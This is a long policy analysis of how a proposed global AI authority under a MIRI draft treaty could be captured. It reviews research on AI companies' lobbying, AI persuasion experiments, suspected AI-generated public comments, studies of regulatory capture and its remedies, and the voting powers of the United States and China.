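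Living people can also defend future generations in court, without a special office. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let children sue over logging on behalf of themselves and unborn generations. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court agreed with young plaintiffs that the country's climate law left too much of the burden until after 2030, and parliament tightened the law. Krajnyák finds that courts tend to accept such arguments when the plaintiffs include children or young people. But similar cases in the United States and Australia failed.

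Young plaintiffs have an advantage over a proxy because they can say what they want, and the other side can question them. They will also live through some of the consequences. An AI catastrophe in 2040 would kill them too, so they can speak for the unborn about that danger with little guesswork.

The interests of the living and the unborn may diverge when a risky decision brings immediate benefits. A sick 80-year-old might accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of human extinction in return for a cure. With 8 billion people alive, that risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. If 100 million people a year would otherwise be born over the next thousand years, it also means 10 million fewer expected births. Philosophers disagree about whether the loss of those births harms anyone, and the patient has little reason to consider it.

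### Decisions that bind for centuries

A world authority could make a mistake that later generations might be unable to correct, either by permitting a model that nobody can switch off or by continuing to ban AI long after researchers had learned to make it safe. The people harmed by an unnecessary ban might never know what they had missed, while the authority's staff and the owners of older models would have reasons to keep the ban.

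The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss argued that each generation should preserve the range of options open to the next. A proxy could apply this principle by asking whether future people could reverse a decision, without guessing what they will prefer. The authority could let the proxy delay any hard-to-reverse decision, perhaps for 90 days, and require the Council to answer the proxy's objections in public. A fixed limit would avoid the open-ended power that worried the Knesset.

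The experience of Hungary and Wales suggests that the proxy should also have a separate office and a budget that the Council can't cut during the proxy's term. Two or three proxies, each chosen by a different body, could challenge one another's claims, which the people they represent can't do. Courts could help if the treaty let individuals bring cases, but the MIRI draft's process for resolving disputes is only between the governments that join.

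These protections would last only as long as governments wanted them. But if the founders made the office impossible to abolish, the generations it was meant to serve could not choose whether to keep it. Letting later generations lift a ban also carries a risk, because people in 2150 might lift it in response to a lobbying campaign rather than a genuine scientific advance. The treaty could require two votes several years apart to loosen any rule permanently, so that a lobby would have to keep its support long enough for others to examine the evidence.

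## Studies of AI companies' influence and of AI-assisted lobbying

The companies that would lobby an AI authority already lobby national governments, and some of their products can now help with the lobbying. Most research on either subject is less than three years old and comes from the United States and Britain.

### What researchers have found companies doing

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying legislators. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine said companies control what information officials see.

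Wei and colleagues count something as capture only if industry influence leaves the public worse off. The experts they interviewed mainly feared that companies would get weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals. Public debate had mostly been about Stigler's version, in which established firms welcome strict rules that keep out competitors. The sample is small and leaves out the companies' own account, so the study is more useful for learning which tactics to look for than for judging how often they work.

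In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of regulatory capture, from private meetings to exaggerated claims about technology, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles on a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around four events between October 2023 and March 2025: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The most common justification for capture, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

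The numbers depend heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. People moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Researchers who worry about capture probably share more articles about lobbying, while Reuters covers summits for many other reasons, so neither sample shows how common lobbying is.

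Coding the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each one separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had no patterns in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the patterns stretch the meaning of capture. For example, a company that ignores copyright law hasn't influenced the regulator by doing so.

Press reports can show that somebody used a tactic, often with names and dates. Birhane and colleagues mention Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. But reporters can't describe meetings they never hear about, and they get much of their information from the industry. One study that Birhane and colleagues cite found that 67% of the people quoted in *The New York Times*' AI coverage represented technology companies and 6% represented civil society.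 Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show whether any tactic changed a rule, so their evidence doesn't fully support their advice that policymakers treat capture as an emergency.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Their range of experience was narrow, but witnesses with similar backgrounds can want different things. At the last hearing, people who had left OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for stricter rules.

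### What the companies spend

According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Companies report one total for all subjects, so Meta's figure also includes lobbying on issues such as competition law.

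Campaign spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group funded mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to help candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration committee, according to official filings, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave the same amount. Birhane and colleagues write that all four companies gave the money to Trump's campaign.

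Three million dollars a year is very little for a company whose business could depend on one rule, so the Tullock paradox seems to apply to AI lobbying too. The campaign money shows that AI companies don't all want the same rules. Their influence may partly cancel out, as in Grossman and Helpman's model, but that doesn't protect people who have no wealthy donor on either side.

### Whether companies mean it when they ask for rules

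In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety offers enormous potential for capture, because powerful organizations could use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the leading companies. He would rely mostly on general laws about fraud, injury and contracts, which courts can apply to any new product. This is reasonable for a chatbot that defames someone, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, because courts mostly award damages after the harm has happened.

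At the first of the Senate hearings, in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government should license the most capable AI models. Critics suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out. He also asked senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source projects, which is some evidence against that suspicion, although OpenAI's most serious rivals weren't small.

A developer can have an honest reason to want a rule that binds everyone. If thorough safety tests delay a product by three months, the only company to run them may lose customers to its rivals. It might then support a law that requires the tests, even though it would have to pay for its own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, since a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits from calling a proposed rule a favour to its rivals.

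Companies' positions on specific bills are more informative than their general appeals. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI opposed it and said the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI may have wanted a single national standard, or it may have preferred a federal law because one was unlikely to pass. Anthropic's changes made the bill less burdensome for Anthropic, but may also have improved it.

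Like Yandle's bootleggers, a selfish company can support a good rule, so an authority doesn't need to know which explanation is right. It would do better to check whether a capable newcomer could comply and whether the company would accept the same limits on the models it already owns.

### How well AI persuades

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

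| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| The best of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

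The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell which partners were making things up. This supports Wendy Wagner's fear that volume alone can win an argument with a regulator.

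In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. But a lobbyist may need an official's change of mind to last only until a vote the next day.

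Officials would probably be harder to persuade than these volunteers because they know more about the subject, they have staff who can check claims, and few would spend 14 minutes typing to a lobbyist's chatbot. But knowledge gave only limited protection in the experiments, where the AI led human persuaders by 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and by 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

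### Letters that nobody wrote

In an earlier experiment, in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the two kinds of email at rates that differed by less than two percentage points. Reply rates are a weak measure of influence, because an office may answer every letter without changing its mind. But the result shows that legislators' offices weren't filtering out much machine-written mail, even from a model far weaker than today's.

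In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7 to 5 to reject a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff expected the plan to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 messages opposing this plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for advocacy, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by GovTech.

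The headline goes beyond what anyone has established. CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The agency contacted about 175 of the senders, and three of the five who replied said they hadn't written to it, Planning Magazine reports. Five replies are too few to estimate how many messages were fake, especially since people whose names were misused may have been more likely to reply.

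The board had other reasons to reject the plan. Almost 40 local governments opposed it, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and many residents worried about the cost. In March 2026, state legislators asked California's attorney general to investigate the campaign, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which had supported the plan.

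Canary Media describes a similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people said they had never sent the comments regulators received in their names. The firm behind that campaign, Speak4, also advertises AI, but it is again unclear whether AI wrote the messages.

Forging public comments does not require AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal American internet rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them for $4.2 million, or about 50 cents each. AI can make forgery cheaper, but the greater danger may be that it makes forgeries harder to recognize. Officials can set aside identical letters, but AI can word each one differently, so that 20,000 forgeries look like the work of 20,000 people.

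### What cheaper lobbying does to a contest

Tullock's contest model can show who gains when messages become cheaper to send. Suppose two equal rivals want the same exemption, worth $40 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the messages the authority receives.

| Cost of a message | Each rival spends | Messages sent | First rival's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for both | $10 million | 1 million each | 50% |
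| 10 cents for both | $10 million | 100 million each | 50% |
| 10 cents for the first, 30 cents for the second | $7.5 million | 75 million and 25 million | 75% |

When the price falls for both, their total spending and their odds stay the same, but the authority now has to deal with 200 million messages.

If the first rival can send messages for a third of what the second pays, it wins three times out of four. Total spending falls from $20 million to $15 million, just as it falls when one side has a smaller stake. The AI in the donation experiment had about the same three-to-one advantage over the fundraisers, but how strangers give away small sums is a poor guide to how regulators respond to lobbying.

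AI developers are well placed to get such an advantage because they can use their best models before anyone else. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the models, developers could also gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A charity might ask a company's model for the best case against that company's exemption and get a deliberately weak one. The charity could protect itself by also asking a competitor's model, as long as the competitor didn't want the same exemption.

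Cheaper tools can also let in groups that couldn't afford to compete before. Suppose each contestant must first pay $5 million for lawyers and technical experts. A third, equally matched rival would stay out of the $40 million contest, because it could expect to gain only $4.4 million before subtracting that $5 million. If AI cut the entry cost to $3 million, the third rival would join. Each contestant would then have a one-in-three chance of winning, and their combined spending on messages would rise from $20 million to about $26.7 million. The extra waste might be worthwhile if the newcomer represented people whom the exemption would harm.

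Olson's argument about people with small stakes also matters less when objecting takes almost no time or money. Someone who wouldn't spend an evening writing an objection might let an AI assistant read the proposal and send a complaint for a cent. But a firm could use the same software to send a million complaints under invented names.

On present evidence, AI seems likely to reduce inequality in writing more than inequality in influence. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models that were available to the public, and the AI matched debating champions even when slowed down. A refugee organization could therefore get excellent written advocacy for the price of a subscription. But a good written argument doesn't get the organization a private meeting or let it offer an official a job, while a company can pay for both as well as the software.

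### When letters stop showing effort

An official could once take a letter as evidence that somebody cared enough to spend an hour writing it. If letters cost a cent to produce, 100,000 of them may come from 100,000 worried people or from one consultant, so the official has good reason to ignore the number.

American agencies may already do this to some extent. Tran and colleagues cite research in which mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules, though other studies they review found that agencies respond to the number of comments. In a survey of 115 former officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Even good comments often leave a rule unchanged; in a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Large numbers of comments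 may have more effect on elected politicians, some of whom sat on the Southern California board.

That agency is considering a system to verify that commenters are human. A world authority would have to rely on governments to confirm people's identities, and a government could invent citizens who agreed with it or refuse identity papers to its critics. Stateless people might have no papers. A small deposit for each comment would discourage mass submissions, but $5 is more than two days' income for someone who earns $2 a day.

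Length limits look more promising, because the AI in Hackenburg's experiments lost its advantage when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. An authority could allow each organization ten pages and give its staff several weeks to check the claims. It would also have to stop companies from evading the limit by filing under many names.

The worst response to AI-assisted lobbying would be for officials to listen only to people they already know. Personal access would become more valuable just as good writing became easier to produce, which would favour companies that can afford to send their scientists to headquarters every month. The authority could instead poll a random sample of the people affected by a decision, since a lobby can't change the result by sending more letters. But lobbyists might use AI to target the people in the sample, so the authority would have to keep their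 names secret until they had answered.

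## Tests that find capture partial or preventable

Twenty thousand letters to a regulator don't amount to capture unless they change what the regulator decides. Many people who allege capture don't check whether that happened. Scholars who have checked have often found that industries get less than Stigler expected, and a few studies have tested ways to reduce what industries get even further.

### What an accuser has to prove

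Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- State what the public interest is, precisely enough that someone else could show the statement to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

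A famous letter that scholars have long quoted as proof of capture fails this test, because it contains only a prediction of what a regulator would do. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He thought the commission that regulated railways could be made "of great use to the railroads".

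In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a re-examination of the case that found no sign of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Moss and Carpenter consider the Civil Aeronautics Board perhaps the best American example of capture, but even there they think the proof that airlines caused the shift is incomplete.

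They admit that their standard may miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are currently more common. At a world authority, missed capture could easily be the more common error, because most of the documents that might prove a company's intent would be secret. The full standard makes sense for a final verdict, but an auditor should need much less evidence to open an inquiry.

### Weak capture and a rule against catastrophe

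Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, from strong capture, which makes the whole arrangement worth abolishing or replacing. Suppose a rule prevents $10 billion of harm and costs $4 billion to obey. If lobbying removes $3 billion of the benefit, the public still gains $3 billion, so the capture is weak. If lobbying removes $7 billion, the public loses $1 billion, so the capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare, in which case abolishing agencies is usually the wrong response.

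Most of the evidence from these tests comes from American agencies that reduce many separate harms. A mine inspectorate that neglects five mines out of 100 can still prevent most accidents. A limit on AI training may not fail so gradually, because a single exempted model could cause the catastrophe the limit is meant to prevent. Favouritism that would count as weak capture in a mine inspectorate might therefore be strong capture in an AI authority.

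### Rules that industries didn't want

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews new regulations, says Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" is false. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, he lists rules he worked on in government. Carmakers strenuously opposed one that required rear-view cameras in new cars, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year. Electricity companies fought a 2015 rule on greenhouse gases. He says officials issued such rules because they believed the benefits exceeded the costs.

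Sunstein chose the examples himself and was defending decisions he had taken part in, so the examples don't show how often industries lose. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute a universal claim. He also thinks researchers should study where officials get their beliefs and which information they trust. This would help researchers detect informational capture.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, question Stigler's reading of his own data. He took the link between long rail journeys and generous truck weight limits as a sign of the railways' influence. But states with long rail journeys may also be sparsely populated, so heavy trucks would endanger fewer people there, and a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. Similarly, states may have licensed an occupation earlier where more people used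 its services and needed protection from bad practitioners.

Deregulation was a bigger problem for Stigler's theory. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and kept fares high. Airlines that flew within a single state were outside its control and charged much less per mile. Senator Edward Kennedy publicized the difference in hearings in 1975, with help from the law professor Stephen Breyer. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large ones opposed it, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. Congress also deregulated trucking in 1980, despite opposition from truckers and their union.

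Companies that had benefited from regulation for decades therefore couldn't always keep it, though the airlines' protection had lasted for 40 years. Critics of airline regulation could point to cheaper flights inside California and Texas, and Congress could abolish the Board. Critics of a world authority would have neither advantage.

### Money and later jobs

Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists studied lobbying more broadly in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They picked Washington lobbyists at random, giving the more active organizations a greater chance of selection, and asked each lobbyist what issue they had most recently worked on. This gave them 98 issues, including many that had never made the news, and they followed each issue for up to four years.

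The side with more money won only slightly more often than chance would predict. One reason is that rich and poor groups often worked together, so resources were less unequal between the two sides than between individual lobbyists. The most common result was no change.

Baumgartner and his colleagues warned that existing policy may already reflect the victories of wealthy groups, which then only have to defend it. Policy inertia would at first protect an AI treaty's strict cap, but the finding is less reassuring about permits that nobody organizes to oppose.

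The evidence on officials who later work for industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also lenient towards other firms where they might have hoped to work. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they had approved weaker applications.

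In 2015, Ed deHaan and three co-authors found a different pattern among 284 US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who had worked on civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later left for private firms had generally pursued their cases at least as aggressively as those who stayed, probably because winning a difficult case advertises a lawyer's skill. Departing lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

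Outsiders can judge a lawyer's work more easily than a patent examiner's. Other lawyers can see who won a lawsuit, but hardly anyone checks whether an examiner should have rejected a particular patent. An AI inspector's work would mostly be secret, so the patent office is probably the closer parallel. But banning inspectors from later jobs in the industry could discourage good engineers from joining the authority.

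### Which agencies get studied

Studying only agencies that have had scandals can make capture look much more common than it is. Suppose industries have captured 20 of 100 agencies, and scandals draw attention to ten of those and to five honest agencies that made mistakes. A study of these 15 agencies would find capture in two-thirds of them, although the share among all 100 is one-fifth.

Capture that leaves no trace causes the opposite error. If proof of the industry's intent survives at only five of the 20 captured agencies, a careful researcher who examines all 100 and applies Carpenter and Moss's standard will report a rate of 5%. Choosing cases at random, as Baumgartner and his colleagues did, corrects only the first error.

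Experiments on remedies partly avoid this difficulty. An experimenter who changes the rules for half of a group can measure the improvement without knowing why the other half behaves badly.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

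Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
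- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked some factories that were still under the old system, without warning their auditors. The table combines the study's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
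|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories had improved the most, and they had good reason to, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

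The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract customers. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, says the regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, and a revised version dated January 2015 included random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks. It adds that conditions were unusually favourable because even the factories and auditors agreed that the old system wasn't working. An industry happy with its inspectors would probably have resisted the changes.

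The bonus for accuracy was also small, with a gap of 17,500 rupees (about $350) between the best and worst pay. That may be enough when a factory saves a modest sum by hiding its pollution, but in Laffont and Tirole's model of inspectors' rewards it would do nothing against a developer with billions at stake.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banks with state charters answer to both state and federal supervisors. A 1994 law led the two to alternate examinations, which took place every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule was fixed, neither supervisor could choose to examine a bank only in its good years. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the grades that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks under the same rules. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, an earlier version of the study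 covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010.

Federal supervisors lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly undid the federal downgrades by raising grades more often. The gap was widest in grades for management quality, where supervisors have the most room for judgement.

The gap between state and federal grades could mean that state supervisors were too soft or that federal supervisors were too harsh. More banks failed in states where the gap was wider, and individual banks with a wide gap were more likely to fail later. This suggests that lenient supervisors were putting off necessary corrections.

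State supervisors may have been lenient for reasons other than capture. Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than anything else the researchers tested, and a supervisor who goes easy on a bank during a recession may be trying to protect local jobs. Some states also lacked money and trained staff. In a January 2012 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by local industry could explain part of the difference. By April 2013 they reported no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of later jobs in banking.

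Agarwal and colleagues also found that supervision became significantly more lenient when the two supervisors began taking turns instead of overseeing each bank at the same time. Having a second supervisor helped researchers detect leniency, but banks had more time to benefit from it once the stricter supervisor came only every other time.

### Which remedies would survive the move

Moss and Carpenter review many defences against capture, most of which rely on an institution outside the agency. The table below covers how the main ones would fare at a world authority.

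| Remedy | What it relies on | Prospects at a world authority |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and rechecks | Enough independent inspectors | Good for counting chips, poor for judging danger |
| Two supervisors | Separate loyalties and a way to settle disagreements | Possible with separate teams inside the authority |
| Review by courts | Judges whom the agency must obey | Poor unless the founders create a court |
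| Press coverage | Documents that reporters can obtain and publish | Poor, because so much would be secret |
| Review of costs and benefits by a central office | A body that oversees many agencies | None exists at world level |

Gujarat's system of rechecks would transfer best to measurements that a second team can repeat. Two teams that count the chips in a data centre should get the same number, as two engineers should when they test the same chimney. But two honest experts can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so a difference between their reports wouldn't prove that either had lied.

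The authority would also have few inspectors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. A large developer could afford to court all of them. Paying evaluators from a central pool would still improve on Anthropic's current arrangement with Accenture, in which Anthropic pays its own evaluator, as Gujarat's factories paid their own auditors.

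**Planted violations.** In the banking study, later failures helped show which supervisor had been too lenient, but an AI authority can't wait for a catastrophe to learn which inspectors were wrong. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which a supervisor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. The authority could hide a few undeclared chips in a data centre, with the owner's cooperation, and count how many teams find and report them. The owner would have to keep the secret, and inspectors might still treat planted chips more strictly than a friendly company's real ones.

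**Divided responsibility.** Economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that splitting information between regulators makes collusion harder. Suppose one team counts a company's chips, another measures its electricity use, and either could expose a hidden training run. If each team independently had a 10% chance of taking a bribe, the company could bribe both only 1% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if both teams answer to the same corrupt director. Dividing the work also spreads scarce experts more thinly, and Moss and Carpenter note that this can make regulators more dependent on the industry.

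The inspectors could be divided by nationality. An American-led team and a Chinese-led team could inspect the same sites on a fixed schedule, and the authority could publish how their grades differed. Each team would probably be softer on its own country's companies, as the Basel regulators tended to be on their largest banks, and might be unfairly harsh on the other's. A third team from elsewhere could recheck the sites where they disagreed. The stricter grade should stand until that recheck was finished, so that a lenient team couldn't cancel a warning the way the state supervisors did.

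American judges can overturn an agency's decision when its evidence is weak, and many of them hold their jobs for life, so neither the industry nor the agency can threaten to remove them. But courts can act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. A world tribunal would need similarly secure judges, and it would have to let smaller states and outside groups bring cases, because a company that received a favour would not complain. It would also need the power to suspend a permit before the model it covers could do harm.

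News coverage can prompt a diffuse public to act. In 1980, Congress passed a law on cleaning up toxic waste over the chemical industry's objections, after national coverage of Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump in New York State. An AI authority could publish a summary of every exemption and the reasons for it without releasing code or military secrets. Reporters could then compare the exemptions, though they would still depend on the authority to describe its decisions honestly.

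Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, two American law professors, argue that the White House office Sunstein ran is hard to capture because it reviews rules on many subjects, so no single industry dominates its work. An authority that regulated only AI would have no such reviewer. The founders could get some of the same benefit by borrowing specialists in aviation, medicine and nuclear safety for short terms to review the authority's exemptions.

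All of these arrangements would last only as long as the Executive Council chose to keep them. The Gujarat experiment tested auditors, not the officials who received their reports, and those officials wanted it to succeed. A higher court had also created Gujarat's audit system in 1996, and when factories later sued to abolish it, they lost. If the Council stopped random inspections at its members' companies, nobody above it could order it to restart them.

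## Which states, firms and factions would be best placed to capture a global AI authority

No global AI authority exists, so any ranking of its likely captors is inferred from the history of other institutions. The order in the middle of the ranking is close to a guess. The MIRI draft at least names the officials, votes and exceptions that a captor would have to use.

Four questions help to compare the candidates:

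- How much could it gain from a favourable decision?
- How cheaply can its members act together?
- What access does it have to the people who decide?
- Could the authority manage without it?

In this section, a government is a captor if it uses the authority to gain an advantage over other countries in a way that undermines the treaty's purposes.

### What happens when members disagree or stay silent

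Under Article III of the draft, the Executive Council can act only if every member agrees. The Technical Body's decisions stand unless a member vetoes them.

The treaty's voting rules make carve-outs easier to approve than enforcement. Under Article IV, the Technical Body can authorize carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow a training run above the 10^24 cap, or give smaller runs a presumption of approval. It goes ahead if neither the United States nor China objects. A challenge inspection needs the active agreement of both, and apparently so does a ruling that a country has broken the treaty. Either power can therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection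 goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

The consensus rule also protects a Director-General whom one power likes. Removal takes two votes, compared with the 48 that dismissed José Bustani, but both powers must cast them. Either power can still refuse to reappoint the Director-General after four years, so one who wanted a second term would try to please both, perhaps by giving each some of the exemptions it asked for.

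The Council's members pay for the regular budget and set the scale of contributions, again by consensus. The draft has no fallback if they can't agree. A government that wanted weak inspections could refuse to approve a larger budget. It wouldn't have to threaten to leave, as the United States did at other world bodies.

In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. The drafters probably had tighter limits in mind, but the wording also allows looser ones. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a company with 100,000 H100 chips could reach 10^24 operations in under three hours, and about 260 times as much in 30 days. The Director-General could also halt one company's type of research for 30 days, and the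 text does not forbid imposing the halt again on day 31.

Any training run above 10^22 operations also needs written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either can refuse or demand changes without giving reasons, and the draft sets no deadline for their decisions. It gives these powers to the United States and China by name. If India joined the Council, it would get a veto over the Technical Body but no inspector with the power to stop a run. Only the Council can amend the treaty, so countries without a seat couldn't change this.

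### The United States and China

These two governments rank first on all four questions. They have the most to gain, only the two of them need to agree, they appoint the Director-General, and the authority would not exist without them.

If the United States and China can each veto a global AI authority's decisions, the most likely way for them to capture it is to trade favours. Suppose an exemption for American firms is worth $10 billion to the United States and costs China $4 billion in lost business, and an exemption for Chinese firms has the reverse effect. Each government would veto the other's exemption if it came up alone, but if they approve both, each country gains a net $6 billion. Companies elsewhere lose business to both sets of firms, and their governments have no vote.

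If either government wanted looser limits, it could also veto every proposal to lower the cap and wait for training to become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If the treaty's research ban failed to slow this, a model trained at the cap four years from now would be as capable as one trained today with 81 times as many operations.

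Scher and colleagues defend this structure as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities". Either power could wreck the agreement by staying out, so a treaty that gave them less control would probably never take effect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) attributes the two-country form to the countries' substantial lead in AI. A small Council can also revise the rules quickly, and the need for consensus makes it harder to weaken them under short-term pressure. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to defensive coalitions that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. Two governments that each expected to be destroyed if the other cheated would have little interest in trading exemptions.

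This is a good argument for giving both powers a veto, but a weaker one for letting the two amend the treaty without other countries or for denying other countries inspectors with the same authority. Their shared fear might also fade after ten years without an incident, while the value of an exemption would probably grow.

### Military and intelligence services

Military and intelligence agencies would want light checks on their own data centres, and they are well placed to get them. Article VII of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues included this to make the treaty acceptable to agencies that might otherwise refuse any monitoring, and they concede that others may find it unfair.

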